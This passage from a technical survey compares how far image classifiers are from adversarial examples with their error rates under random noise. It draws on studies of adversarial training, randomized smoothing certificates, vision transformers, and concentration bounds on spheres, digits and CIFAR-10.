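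Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, measured both distances and searched for the shortest Gaussian noise that changed the label. Their models included the Madry network and an ordinary network whose input they thresholded at 0.5. They also built a classifier called ABS, which has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. The first three numeric columns are medians over images.

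| Model | Per-pixel distance | Euclidean distance | Length of shortest harmful noise | Noise length divided by Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.08 | 1.1 | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Ordinary network, thresholded input | 0.34 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.34 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| ABS | 0.23 | 2.3 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| ABS, thresholded input | 0.44 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 4.3 |

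In the second row, thresholding alone, without any adversarial training, raised the per-pixel distance to that of the Madry network but lowered the Euclidean distance and the tolerance to noise. Digits have some grey pixels along their edges, and a threshold magnifies even small changes to those pixels.

The last column varies by only about a quarter, although the models work in very different ways. Euclidean distance and tolerance to noise rose and fell together, as the linear prediction implies, and the Madry network was not an outlier. Its poor accuracy at σ = 0.3 does not contradict this, because the search measures the weakest noise that causes an error, while accuracy depends on all errors at one fairly high noise level. A network whose errors increase quickly as noise grows can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, and thresholding would have that effect.

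### A worked case from published averages

Neither study computes the distance ratio for these digit networks, but combining their average figures gives a rough value.

| | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Noise error rate μ at σ = 0.3 | 3.1% | 21.8% |
| −Φ⁻¹(μ) | 1.87 | 0.78 |
| Linear prediction | 0.3 × 1.87 = 0.56 | 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.23 |
| Median attack distance | 1.1 | 1.4 |
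| Distance ratio | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The two studies used different ordinary networks with similar accuracy, but apparently the same release of the defended network. Both ratios are probably too high, because average error rates make the predicted distance too short. The ordinary network's ratio of 2.0 isn't evidence of a curved boundary, since the linear digit classifiers of Lyu and colleagues would have a ratio of about 2.5 at the same noise scale.

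Averaging is unlikely to explain the ratio of 6.0. Suppose that every image had a single flat boundary. For half the images, the attacks found no error closer than 1.4, and noise at σ = 0.3 would cross a boundary at that distance less than twice in a million tries. Per-pixel attacks found an error within 0.3 for only 12% of images. An error at a Euclidean distance below 0.3 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.3, so the boundary is at least σ away for the remaining 38%, and noise would cross it at most 16% of the time. Even if noise caused an error half the time for the worst 12%, and every time for the few images that the network gets wrong without noise, the average error rate would be about 13%, compared with the measured 21.8%. Several wrong labels at nearly the same distance could raise this limit, but many images would need them to explain the difference.

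The attack distance could also be too long. On this network, Schott and colleagues found a median of 9.0 with DeepFool and 4.8 with a Euclidean version of PGD, but only 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) reports that, for one image of a zero, an attack on the Madry network found an error at 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and at 2.1 after 10,000. The paper attributes this to gradients close to zero in parts of the input space, which slow the attack. The true median may therefore be below 1.4. However, it is unlikely to be below the per-pixel median of 0.34, and even that value would give a ratio of about 1.5.

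Ford and colleagues say that the defended network violates the assumption of linearity. Their figures suggest that the ordinary digit network does too. They also tested noise projected onto the 100 directions in which digit images vary most. The projected noise has a length of only about 3, compared with 8.4 for the full noise, yet the ordinary network's error rate was 36.7% under the projected noise and 3.1% under the full noise. Projection cannot increase the part of the noise that points towards a flat boundary. With nine wrong labels, a linear classifier's error rate under the projected noise could therefore be at most nine times the 3.1% rate, plus the 0.8% rate on clean images, or 28.7% in total. Unless clipping of the pixel values distorted the comparison, no linear classifier could produce both the 3.1% and the 36.7% error rates.

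### Stability under noise at different resolutions

*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) is an early report that networks could be stable in noise and still open to attack, based on digit classifiers and OverFeat, an ImageNet network. When noise was added to the adversarial images, it restored the correct label reliably only if it was considerably stronger than the distortion that had produced the error. This is evidence against tiny isolated pockets of errors, because even moderate noise would almost always move an image out of such a pocket. If the errors lay behind a flat boundary instead, at least half of the noisy copies would remain errors however strong the noise.

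Sutton and colleagues ran their test on several datasets besides CIFAR-10, so their results can be compared across image sizes. The table gives the share of attackable test images with at least one error among the 2,000 perturbations drawn from the largest ball, whose radius was ten times the attack distance. The last column is calculated for a single flat boundary at the attack distance.

| Dataset and network | Input dimensions | Measured | Flat boundary |
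|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, small VGG networks | 784 | 57% | 99% |
| German traffic signs, small VGG networks | 2,700 | 36% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, small VGG networks | 3,072 | 41% | 0.003% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 2.5% | practically 0 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 1.4% | practically 0 |

Much of the ImageNet networks' far greater apparent stability in the measured column comes from their higher image resolution. If the boundary is flat, noise must be about 12 times as long as the adversarial distance to cause 1% errors on a Fashion-MNIST image, and about 167 times as long on an ImageNet image of this size. Noise at ten times the adversarial distance is therefore a severe test for the small images but a very mild one for the large ones.

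For an ImageNet image on which one perturbation in 2,000 succeeds, the linear prediction is about a twelfth of the attack distance. Either the attack is poor or the errors lie in many more directions than they would in a half-space. The same two explanations apply to CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs.

On Fashion-MNIST, attack distances depart from the linear prediction in both directions. At five times the attack distance, 13% of images had an error, though flat boundaries would give almost none, so the attack distance for these images is longer than predicted. At ten times the attack distance, a flat boundary would produce about five errors in 2,000 tries, but 43% of images had none, so the attack distance for most of them must be shorter than predicted. A weak attack cannot explain these shorter distances. The medians in Ford and colleagues' clean-image plot could hide this kind of mixture.

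### Probabilistic robustness

Since about 2019, a separate line of research has studied errors in noise as "probabilistic robustness", the probability that a classifier keeps the right label when its input changes at random. For one image and Gaussian noise, this probability is 1 − μ. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 models and seven datasets. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) continues the work on training.

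The main CIFAR-10 comparison uses a single architecture, ResNet-18, so the differences between networks come from training. It counts only images that the network labels correctly without noise. The noise shifts each pixel value by a random amount drawn uniformly between −γ and γ, so its standard deviation is σ = γ/√3. For a flat boundary that depends on many pixels, this noise acts almost exactly like Gaussian noise with the same σ. The table gives average error rates, each followed by the linear prediction calculated from it.

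| Noise range γ | σ | Ordinary | Trained on uniform noise | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.017 | 2.4%: 0.034 | 0.9%: 0.041 | 0.4%: 0.046 |
| 0.08 | 0.046 | 23.8%: 0.033 | 9.1%: 0.062 | 2.1%: 0.094 |
| 0.10 | 0.058 | 38.4%: 0.017 | 17.7%: 0.054 | 3.4%: 0.105 |
| 0.12 | 0.069 | 52.9%: none | 29.5%: 0.037 | 5.2%: 0.113 |

If every image had one flat boundary, the distance predicted from the average error rate could only rise as the noise grew, because the images nearest the boundary cause nearly all the errors in weak noise and the others contribute more in stronger noise. Only the adversarially trained network shows this pattern throughout. The ordinary network's predicted distance falls, and its error rate passes 50%, which a single flat boundary cannot produce for a correctly labelled image. Stronger noise may reach regions with more of the wrong labels, or the boundary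 may bend towards the image at that range. Either way, the linear prediction for an ordinary network depends on the noise scale.

The study also reports that, with the ordinary network and γ = 0.03, about 90% of the correctly labelled images each had an error rate of at most 1%. The linear prediction for each of these images is therefore at least 0.040. The prediction from the average error rate was 0.034, which is too short for them.

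Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training brings robustness to noise "for free", while training on noise does little against attacks. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, the adversarially trained network kept 46.3% accuracy, and the noise-trained networks fell to nearly zero. Part of the gain in noise robustness follows from the design of the test. The per-pixel limit in adversarial training was apparently 0.03, and uniform noise with γ = 0.03 stays within it, so this noise cannot cause an error on an image that has none within that limit. Gaussian noise on MNIST exceeded the training limit, and the adversarially trained network did worse on it than the ordinary one.

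The result also seems to contradict Ford and colleagues, who found that noise training increased tolerance to noise more than adversarial training did. Much of this is probably because they trained on far stronger noise and also counted images that the network gets wrong without noise, which are more common after adversarial training. When each network's clean accuracy is multiplied by its accuracy in noise, the noise-trained network is ahead at γ = 0.08, with about 86% against 82%, but behind at γ = 0.10, with 78% against 81%.

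*PRBench* does not test the linear prediction, because its attack results do not give Euclidean distances. An error within 0.03 per pixel could be at any Euclidean distance up to 1.7 from a CIFAR-10 image. If there is no such error, we know only that the nearest one is more than 0.03 away. Both bounds are compatible with any of the predictions in the table.

### Transformers and pretrained models

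Ford and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. Vision transformers instead cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. Two studies found transformers harder to attack. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two families on 1,000 ImageNet images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) links the advantage to transformers learning features with less fine detail.

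Relying less on fine detail would not by itself change a network's distance ratio, because it affects the boundary's orientation, and the linear prediction for independent noise is the same for every orientation.

Differences in training may explain some of the advantage. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) tested a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The transformer labelled 97% of clean images correctly and none under a Euclidean PGD attack. It scored 0.183 on the study's measure of how scarce successful perturbations are, almost the same as a ResNet-18 trained with similar data augmentation.

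*RobustART* (2021) tried to separate the effects of architecture from those of training by training all models under the same conditions. Transformers still resisted attacks better than convolutional networks, but they did worse in natural noise. This would matter for the linear prediction if the same pattern held for Gaussian noise alone, because with a single flat boundary around each image, a network cannot have longer adversarial distances than another and also make more errors in the same noise. Transformers would then tend to have higher distance ratios than convolutional networks. This is only a hint, because natural noise includes more than Gaussian noise.

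The evidence on pretraining is contradictory. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* reports that pretraining on larger datasets does not improve resistance to attack unless it includes adversarial training. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) reports that pretraining on larger datasets does improve resistance, and that larger models tend to be more robust. Neither result shows whether pretraining changes the distance ratio, because the ratio stays the same if adversarial distance and noise tolerance increase in proportion.

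None of these transformer studies compares noise errors with Euclidean distances image by image, and such a comparison also seems to be missing for large pretrained models. It would not require new methods, since *PRBench* already includes vision transformers of several sizes. The same code could estimate μ for each image, and a Euclidean attack could then measure the distance.

Comparisons for models that do not classify images also seem to be missing. The formula would apply directly to sound recordings or sensor readings, which, like images, are lists of numbers. Text is harder, because adding Gaussian noise to a word has no obvious meaning. One could add the noise to the numerical vectors that represent words inside a language model, but most points near those vectors correspond to no word, so an attacker might not be able to produce an error found there by editing the text.

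## Smoothed classifiers, where the prediction becomes a guarantee

For an ordinary network, the half-space formula only predicts the distance to the nearest error, and the true distance can be smaller or larger. Randomized smoothing uses the network to build a second classifier, and the same formula gives a distance within which that classifier's label cannot change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved this guarantee, after two earlier papers had proved weaker versions.

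### From a noisy vote to a certified radius

A smoothed classifier is built from an ordinary classifier, called the base network, and a noise scale σ. It runs the base network on many copies of an image, each with random noise of scale σ added, and outputs the most frequent label. If the base network labels a share p = 1 − μ of the noisy copies correctly, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier is correct. Moving the image by a vector δ moves every noisy copy by δ, and the smoothed classifier remains correct as long as p stays above one half.

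Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, give a short proof of how far p can fall.

1. Only the component of the noise along δ matters. Averaging the network's answers over all other directions leaves a function of one variable, z, which is the share of correct answers among copies whose noise has component z.
2. Moving the image changes how often each z occurs. Values far in the direction of δ become more common and values on the opposite side become rarer, by a factor that rises steadily with z.
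3. The move therefore does the most damage if the network is right for every z below some threshold and wrong for every z above it. This error set is a half-space at distance σΦ⁻¹(p), facing the direction of the move.

In this worst case, the share of correct answers after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ). This share stays above one half while |δ| is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base network with the same p has at least as large a share of correct answers after the move.

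With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. In the worst case, a move of 0.25 lowers the share of correct answers to 91%, a move of 0.5 to 63%, and a move of 0.58 to 50%.

This is the two-class form of the theorem. If the most common wrong label has share q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). In the example, if nine wrong labels split the errors equally, the radius would rise to 0.67. The practical procedure assumes all errors could have the same label, so it uses the two-class form.

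Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the image to choose the label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence. They put this limit into the formula, or abstain if it is one half or less. They trained their base networks on images with noise of the same scale, because a network that has never seen noisy images often mislabels them. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it reached a radius of 3 on 12% of images, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

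### The formula as an upper and a lower limit

Since σΦ⁻¹(p) equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the certified radius equals both the linear prediction and the isoperimetric bound. It is an upper bound on the median distance from noisy copies of the image to an error of the base network, and a lower bound on the distance from the clean image to a change in the smoothed classifier's label.

Both limits fit into one line. If E is the base network's error set, X a noisy copy and δ a move of length t, then

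P(X + δ is in E) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ) ≤ P(X lies within t of E).

To change the smoothed classifier's answer, an attacker has to find one move δ that turns many noisy copies into errors at once. The probability on the left is the fraction of copies that are errors after this shared move. An attacker of the base network can move each copy in its own best direction, which gives the probability on the right. For a half-space, the best direction is the same for every copy, so a δ in that direction makes all three terms equal. When t is the certified radius, the middle term is one half, so a shared move of that length produces errors on at most half of the copies, while separate moves produce errors on at least half.

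These distances can differ widely for other error sets. The table assumes two labels, σ = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and 3,072 dimensions, so the certified radius is 0.23 in every row.

| Error set of the base network | Base network, from clean image | Base network, median from noisy copies | Smoothed classifier, from clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Everything outside a ball | 5.71 | 0.17 | 1.36 |
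| Fine specks filling 1% of every region | almost 0 | almost 0 | label never changes |

With the specks, every image is next to an error, but noise hits an error only 1% of the time wherever the image moves, so the vote never changes. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to the base network. An isolated error close to a clean image has almost no effect on the smoothed classifier, and the panda's "indri" may be such an error.

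*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) uses smoothing to make a learned classifier robust. The fastest known algorithms for learning a half-space from imperfectly labelled data output the sign of a polynomial rather than a half-space, and the resulting decision boundary can pass close to a large share of all inputs. Lange and Vasilyan constrain the polynomial so that random noise seldom changes its sign, then relabel the points where noise changes it too often. The final classifier is nearly as robust to attack as a half-space.

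### Attacks on smoothed classifiers

An attack on a smoothed classifier should never find an adversarial example closer than the certified radius, except in the rare cases where the estimate of p was too high. Attacks can show how far above the certified radius the true distance might be.

Cohen and colleagues attacked their ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25, with certified radii at 99% confidence. They used a form of PGD with 20 steps of length 0.1, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. The attack changed the label of 17% of the correctly classified, certified images within 1.5 times the certified radius, and of 53% within twice the radius.

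For about half of these images, the true distance is at most twice the guaranteed one. The other 47% may be more robust than that, or the attack may have failed. The attack maximised the network's average loss on noisy copies instead of the share of copies with a particular wrong label, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the attacker's real objective. Its steps also added up to at most 2.0, which is barely enough. With 100,000 copies, the certified radius in this test can be as large as 0.98, and the attack then has to search out to 1.96.

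A ratio near 2 can also occur without a curved boundary. A linear classifier with 1,000 labels can reach 1.8 at μ = 0.01, and more when p is low. If p = 0.6 and two wrong labels have probability 0.2 each, the two-class radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.06, but the full theorem guarantees 0.14.

*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) found a much larger gap. The paper tested a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images, with smoothing at σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.15, and a version retrained on noise at σ = 0.25. The three attacks, HSJA, SurFree and RayS, used only the classifier's output labels and were limited to 2,000 queries per image. The average attack distances were at least 30 times the certified radii.

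Part of this gap comes from the attacks. All three found errors farther away when the smoothed classifier used fewer noisy copies for each answer, even though the boundary of the ideal smoothed classifier does not depend on the number of copies. With few copies, the answers near the boundary are partly random, which disrupts the binary search that all three attacks use to locate it. Maho and colleagues also consider attackers who want the wrong label at least 80% of the time and so have to go slightly past the boundary, but this adds only about a tenth of σ for a flat boundary and 100 copies per answer.

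The estimate of p can produce an equally large gap. If the base network labels all 100,000 noisy copies correctly, the lower limit on p is 0.99993 and the certified radius is 3.8σ, however close p really is to 1. At σ = 0.05 this ceiling is 0.19. The distance to a flat boundary at 5.7 would then be 30 times the certified radius, and certifying the full distance would take more copies than anyone could run. The ceiling probably affected these results, because the same network had larger certified radii at σ = 0.15 than at σ = 0.05, whereas a flat boundary would give the same radius at both scales if p were known exactly. A boundary that bends away from the image could also produce the increase. When p is well below 0.99993, the estimate matters much less. In the example with a radius of 0.58, using 100,000 copies lowers the certified radius only to 0.57, though using 100 copies would lower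 it to about 0.34.

The shape of the error set also matters. For one image, Maho and colleagues used a gradient-based attack to find a nearby error of the base network, then continued in the same direction. The smoothed classifier did not change its label until about 4.0 farther along. If the boundary were a single flat surface, both classifiers would have changed at the same point, so this image's error set is not a half-space. They explain the gap with a formula from reliability engineering that extends FORM to curved surfaces. Smoothing pushes the boundary outward where it bends away from the image.

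However, gentle curvature cannot explain a gap between the certified radius and the true distance. It moves the smoothed boundary outward by about σ²T/2, where T is the sum of the principal curvatures, but it also lowers μ, which lengthens the exact certified radius by the same amount. Unless p is too close to 1 to measure, a gap means that the error set differs from a half-space more drastically, with errors on many sides of the image or in scattered pockets.

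Larger certified radii did not come with larger attack distances in these tests. The retrained network at σ = 0.25 had larger certified radii than the ordinary one at σ = 0.15, but about the same accuracy and attack distances. Against RayS, it did worse than the ordinary ResNet-50 without smoothing. Because the attacks were weak and the certificates had a ceiling, these results are weak evidence of the true distances. The PGD results are better evidence, since they put the true distance within a factor of two of the guarantee for about half the images.

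### Certificates beyond the standard radius

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the label shares alone cannot certify a larger radius, because a half-space with the same shares would violate it. Certifying a larger radius requires another measurement that rules out this half-space. A successful certificate of this kind gives evidence about the shape of the error set without running an attack.

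One such measurement is the gradient of p, which is how quickly the share of correct answers changes as the image moves. For a given p, a half-space has the steepest possible gradient. A smaller measured gradient therefore rules out the half-space, although the errors could still all be scattered on one side of the image. Levine and colleagues show that the worst case is then a slab of correct labels between two parallel regions of errors. With a gradient of zero, the two regions are equally large, and the radius is slightly less than the standard radius for half as many errors.

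The possible gain is therefore small when the network is nearly always right. At σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, even a gradient of zero raises the certified radius only from 0.58 to 0.64. At p = 0.6, a zero gradient raises the radius from 0.06 to 0.17. On a two-dimensional dataset of interlocking spirals, Levine and colleagues saw clear gains mainly for the class surrounded on several sides by the other.

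Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, independently derived the same certificate and proved that it equals the standard radius only if the classifier is linear. On the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks of Cohen and colleagues, the certificate increased the Euclidean radii only marginally. This is weak evidence that the networks are close to linear, because errors on both sides of the image would also have produced small gains at high p. Estimating the whole gradient would take about 10 billion noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, so Mohapatra and colleagues estimated only its length. They also proved that all the higher derivatives of p together determine the exact region in which p stays above one half, so in principle more measurements would identify that region.

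Levine and colleagues also devised a test that needs less computation, called dipole smoothing, which classifies two copies of the image for each noise vector, one with the noise added and one with it subtracted. With one flat boundary and p above one half, the two copies cannot both be errors. If both are sometimes errors, the errors cannot all lie in one direction, and the certified radius grows. At σ = 0.25, this gave modest gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially with a million samples, and mostly for images with small certified radii. These gains are evidence against a single half-space of errors, but they are compatible with several flat boundaries, since different wrong labels can lie on opposite sides of an image.

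*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a second noise distribution that leaves out the longest noise vectors. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has μ = 1% and we keep only the shorter half of the vectors. With a flat boundary, the error rate would still be 0.94%, because the lengths hardly differ. If the errors all lay outside a ball around the image, the rate would fall to zero. Comparing the error rates under the two distributions therefore helps to distinguish a boundary that lies to one side of the image from one that surrounds it.

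Li and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the shortest noise vectors never causes an error, the certified radius can be at least 0.02σ√n in sufficiently high dimension n. For ImageNet at σ = 0.25, this is 1.9. The proof replaces Gaussian noise with a related distribution whose vectors vary far more in length, so leaving out the long ones has a substantial effect. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, a 2024 follow-up, relaxes the condition slightly and derives a bound that it shows is essentially equivalent to the first, although it seems to grow faster than √n.

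The standard radius does not grow with the dimension if σ is fixed, but it can grow if higher resolution allows stronger noise. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling an image's height and width allows twice the noise and twice the certified radius, because averaging each block of four pixels brings the noise back to its original level. This gain comes from the redundancy of large images, while the gain from double sampling depends on where the errors lie.

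Li and colleagues report that a well-trained ImageNet network may meet their condition for a significant share of images, and that their method certified consistently larger radii than the standard one on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These results suggest that long noise vectors cause more than their share of errors, as they would if the boundary partly surrounded the image. The *PRBench* results for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network are consistent with this, since its error rate rose faster with the noise scale than it would have if the boundaries were flat. But the size of the gain in radius does not measure how far the boundary is from flat, because the worst-case error set for the modified noise is not a half-space. Sampling can also show only that errors from short vectors are rare, not that they never occur.

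## Comparisons based on ordinary test error

The isoperimetric bound requires a Gaussian distribution, which the experiments so far created by adding noise. Other studies measure the error rate on the data distribution without added noise. In this section, μ is the ordinary test error, the probability that a classifier mislabels a new input from the same source as its training data. The distance is the average distance from such inputs to the nearest error. If a bound of this kind held for photographs, it would apply directly to clean images, and a network's test error alone would limit its robustness. But nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so the clearest test uses artificial data.

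### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. Half of the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3. The spheres do not touch, so a perfect classifier exists.

For a random point on the inner sphere, each coordinate is very nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n. Putting this value in place of σ in the isoperimetric bound gives the optimal curve,

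Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

An error set that covers a fraction μ of the sphere can be at most about this far from the average point, and it gets there only if it is a cap, the part of the sphere that a half-space cuts off. For n = 500 the curve gives 0.104 at μ = 0.01 and 0.213 at one error in a million. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, so even the best possible classifier with 1% error has errors very close to most inputs. (The paper's proof sketch has an extra factor of √2 in the distance. The plotted curve omits it and matches the distances that the researchers measured to actual caps.)

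The attack searched only along the sphere, so any point it found on the inner sphere that the network assigned to the outer one was an error. A classifier that labels both spheres correctly must still change its label somewhere in the 0.3-wide gap between them, so an attack that could leave the sphere could change the label without finding an error.

The experiment used three architectures. Two were standard networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. One had two layers of 1,000 units and the other had eight layers of 2,000. The third was a "quadratic network", which squares 1,000 weighted sums of the inputs and adds up the results. Gilmer and colleagues trained each architecture on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, or on an unlimited supply of fresh ones. They trained four networks for each combination, 60 in all. Several times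 during training, they estimated the error rate from a million random samples and the average distance by running 1,000 steps of PGD from each of 100 random points.

All the networks stayed near the optimal curve from early in training until their errors became too rare to count. Gilmer and colleagues were surprised that a network with 29 million parameters followed the same relationship as the much simpler quadratic network.

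Some networks appeared slightly better than optimal, which must be measurement error. PGD may have overestimated their distances. Sampling also adds error. When the error set is a cap, distances from individual points have a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the average of 100 has a standard error of about 0.0045, which is 4% of the optimum at μ = 0.01. The measured error rate is uncertain too. At a rate of one in 100,000, a million samples contain only about ten errors, and four extra by chance would lower the calculated optimum by about 2%.

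Being near the curve does not mean that the errors form a cap. The quadratic network gives the same output for x and −x, so its errors come in opposite pairs and cannot fill a single cap. If they filled two opposite caps with a combined probability of 1%, the average distance would be 0.080, about a quarter below the optimum. So either "near the curve" includes shortfalls of this size or the attack overestimated this network's distances.

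### A network with no observed errors

In a separate experiment, a two-layer ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 10 million random samples from each of the inner and outer spheres. The attack still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18.

The network made no errors in 10 million samples, so its error rate is at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. The optimal curve gives a distance of 0.223 at that rate and longer distances at lower rates, so the optimal distance for this network is at least 0.223. The measured distance is at most 81% of the optimal distance, and the true distance is no longer than the measured one, apart from a small sampling error.

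The gap is much wider when measured in probability. A cap at an average distance of 0.18 would cover about one point in 35,000, which would have produced nearly 300 errors in the sample. The network's errors are therefore at least 90 times rarer than those of a cap at the same distance.

Slices through the input space illustrate how errors can be rare yet close. The network's boundary ran almost exactly midway between the spheres in a slice along two random directions, but in a slice along two directions the attack had found, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice met the outer sphere.

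These errors are avoidable. The quadratic network's boundary is an ellipsoid whose 500 axes can be checked individually. When the network trained on an unlimited supply of examples, every axis ended up within the range that separates the spheres perfectly, so no adversarial examples remained. When it trained on a million examples, 325 axes were outside that range, yet it made no errors in 10 million random samples from each sphere. Random samples can miss such flaws because each point averages over all the axes, while an attacker can choose the direction of a single bad axis.

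### Handwritten digits and unequal variance

The same paper contains a counterexample from real data. An ordinary convolutional network for MNIST digits had a test error of 0.007 and an average attack distance of 1.3. To find out how far away the errors could have been, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error set by hand. They placed a flat boundary perpendicular to the first principal component, the direction in which digit images vary most, so that the half-space beyond it contained 1% of the training images. On the test images, this half-space gave an error rate of 0.01, and the average distance to it was 6.59.

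The network made slightly fewer errors than the half-space, but its errors were only a fifth as far away. No theorem based on test error alone could explain a distance of 1.3 for digits, because the half-space would be a counterexample.

On the sphere, the data have the same spread in every direction, so all half-spaces with the same error rate are equally far from the average input. Digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and nearly all of their variance lies in the first 100 of 784 principal directions. If the data are roughly Gaussian with standard deviation s in the direction perpendicular to a flat boundary, the typical distance to the boundary is sΦ⁻¹(1 − μ), where μ is the error rate. The half-space with distance 6.59 would correspond to s = 2.8. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to a direction of low variance. Its error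 rate was only 0.0001, but its average distance was 0.084, corresponding to s = 0.02.

In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) proved the corresponding bound for Gaussian data with unequal variances. The median Euclidean distance to the error set is at most s_max Φ⁻¹(1 − μ), where s_max is the largest standard deviation in any direction. The error set that attains this bound is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that direction.

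The ordinary digit network's figures are consistent with a flat boundary facing a direction with s = 0.53. A flat boundary that faces the wrong direction falls short of the limit, as a curved one can, so the network's distance from the limit is not evidence that its boundary is curved.

For digits, even the hand-made half-space is not the best possible error set. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, built error sets from 20 balls centred on training images. Within a Euclidean distance of 1.58 of their set lay 2.2% of test digits, compared with 3.9% for a half-space constructed by Gilmer and colleagues' method, although both sets contained only about 1% of the digits. The true limit for digits is therefore probably further still from what networks achieve. (Gilmer and colleagues cite a distance of 5.0 for the adversarially trained MNIST network,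 which would have closed most of the gap, but the stronger attacks described earlier reduced it to 1.4.)

### Searching for the limit on photographs

For real photographs, researchers usually fix a test error rate and an attack size, then look for the error set that has the fewest images within that distance of it. The share of images within that distance is the lowest error rate under attack that any classifier with that test error could have.

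Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated this limit directly from images, without assuming a formula for their distribution. For attacks that can change each pixel by only a bounded amount, they drew boxes around dense clusters of training images and counted everything outside the boxes as errors. They then enlarged this error set by the attack size and counted the test images inside the enlarged set. They proved that the estimate converges to the true limit if the numbers of boxes and images grow together at suitable rates, but with the data available the estimate could be far off.

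Prescott and colleagues used half-spaces instead, choosing among the principal directions of the data and reweighted versions of them. On artificial Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where the exact answer was 84.13%, their method gave 84.18%. Every error set that the box method found covered all the samples once enlarged. The half-spaces also did much better than the boxes on images. Before enlargement, the error sets in the table contain about 1% of digits or 5% to 6% of CIFAR-10 images.

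| Dataset and per-pixel attack limit | Within reach, boxes | Within reach, half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

Both methods find actual error sets, so the lowest possible error rate under attack is at most the figure shown, apart from sampling error. A better search could only lower this figure and widen its gap from the error rates of trained networks under attack.

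The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues had a test error of 12.7% and an error rate of 53.0% under attacks of 8/255. Mahloujifar and colleagues constructed error regions from boxes, with a comparable test error, and got an error rate of only 29.2% under the same attacks. On MNIST they got 8.3%, against 10.7% for the network, and concluded that the network was close to the limit. Results with half-spaces contradicted that conclusion two years later, with fewer than 2% of digits within attack distance of the error region.

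Prescott and colleagues concluded that the geometry of the image distribution cannot be the main reason networks are vulnerable on these datasets. Their result rules out the explanation that test error alone forces errors to be close, but it does not provide a robust classifier. One can define a classifier that is wrong exactly on the chosen half-space, but only by using the correct labels everywhere else, and no known training method produces it.

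### Limits from image generators

Another approach replaces the unknown distribution of photographs with an image generator, a network that turns a vector of random Gaussian numbers (the latent vector) into an image. The isoperimetric inequality applies exactly to the latent vectors. Getting a limit for images also requires knowing how far an image can move when its latent vector moves by a given amount.

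Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit on adversarial distance without using the test error. If a classifier divides images equally among ten labels, each label's region has probability 0.1 and the other nine regions together have probability 0.9. The isoperimetric inequality then limits how far images in each region can be from the other nine. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, separates limits of this kind, which apply even to a classifier that makes no mistakes, from those that follow from nonzero test error.

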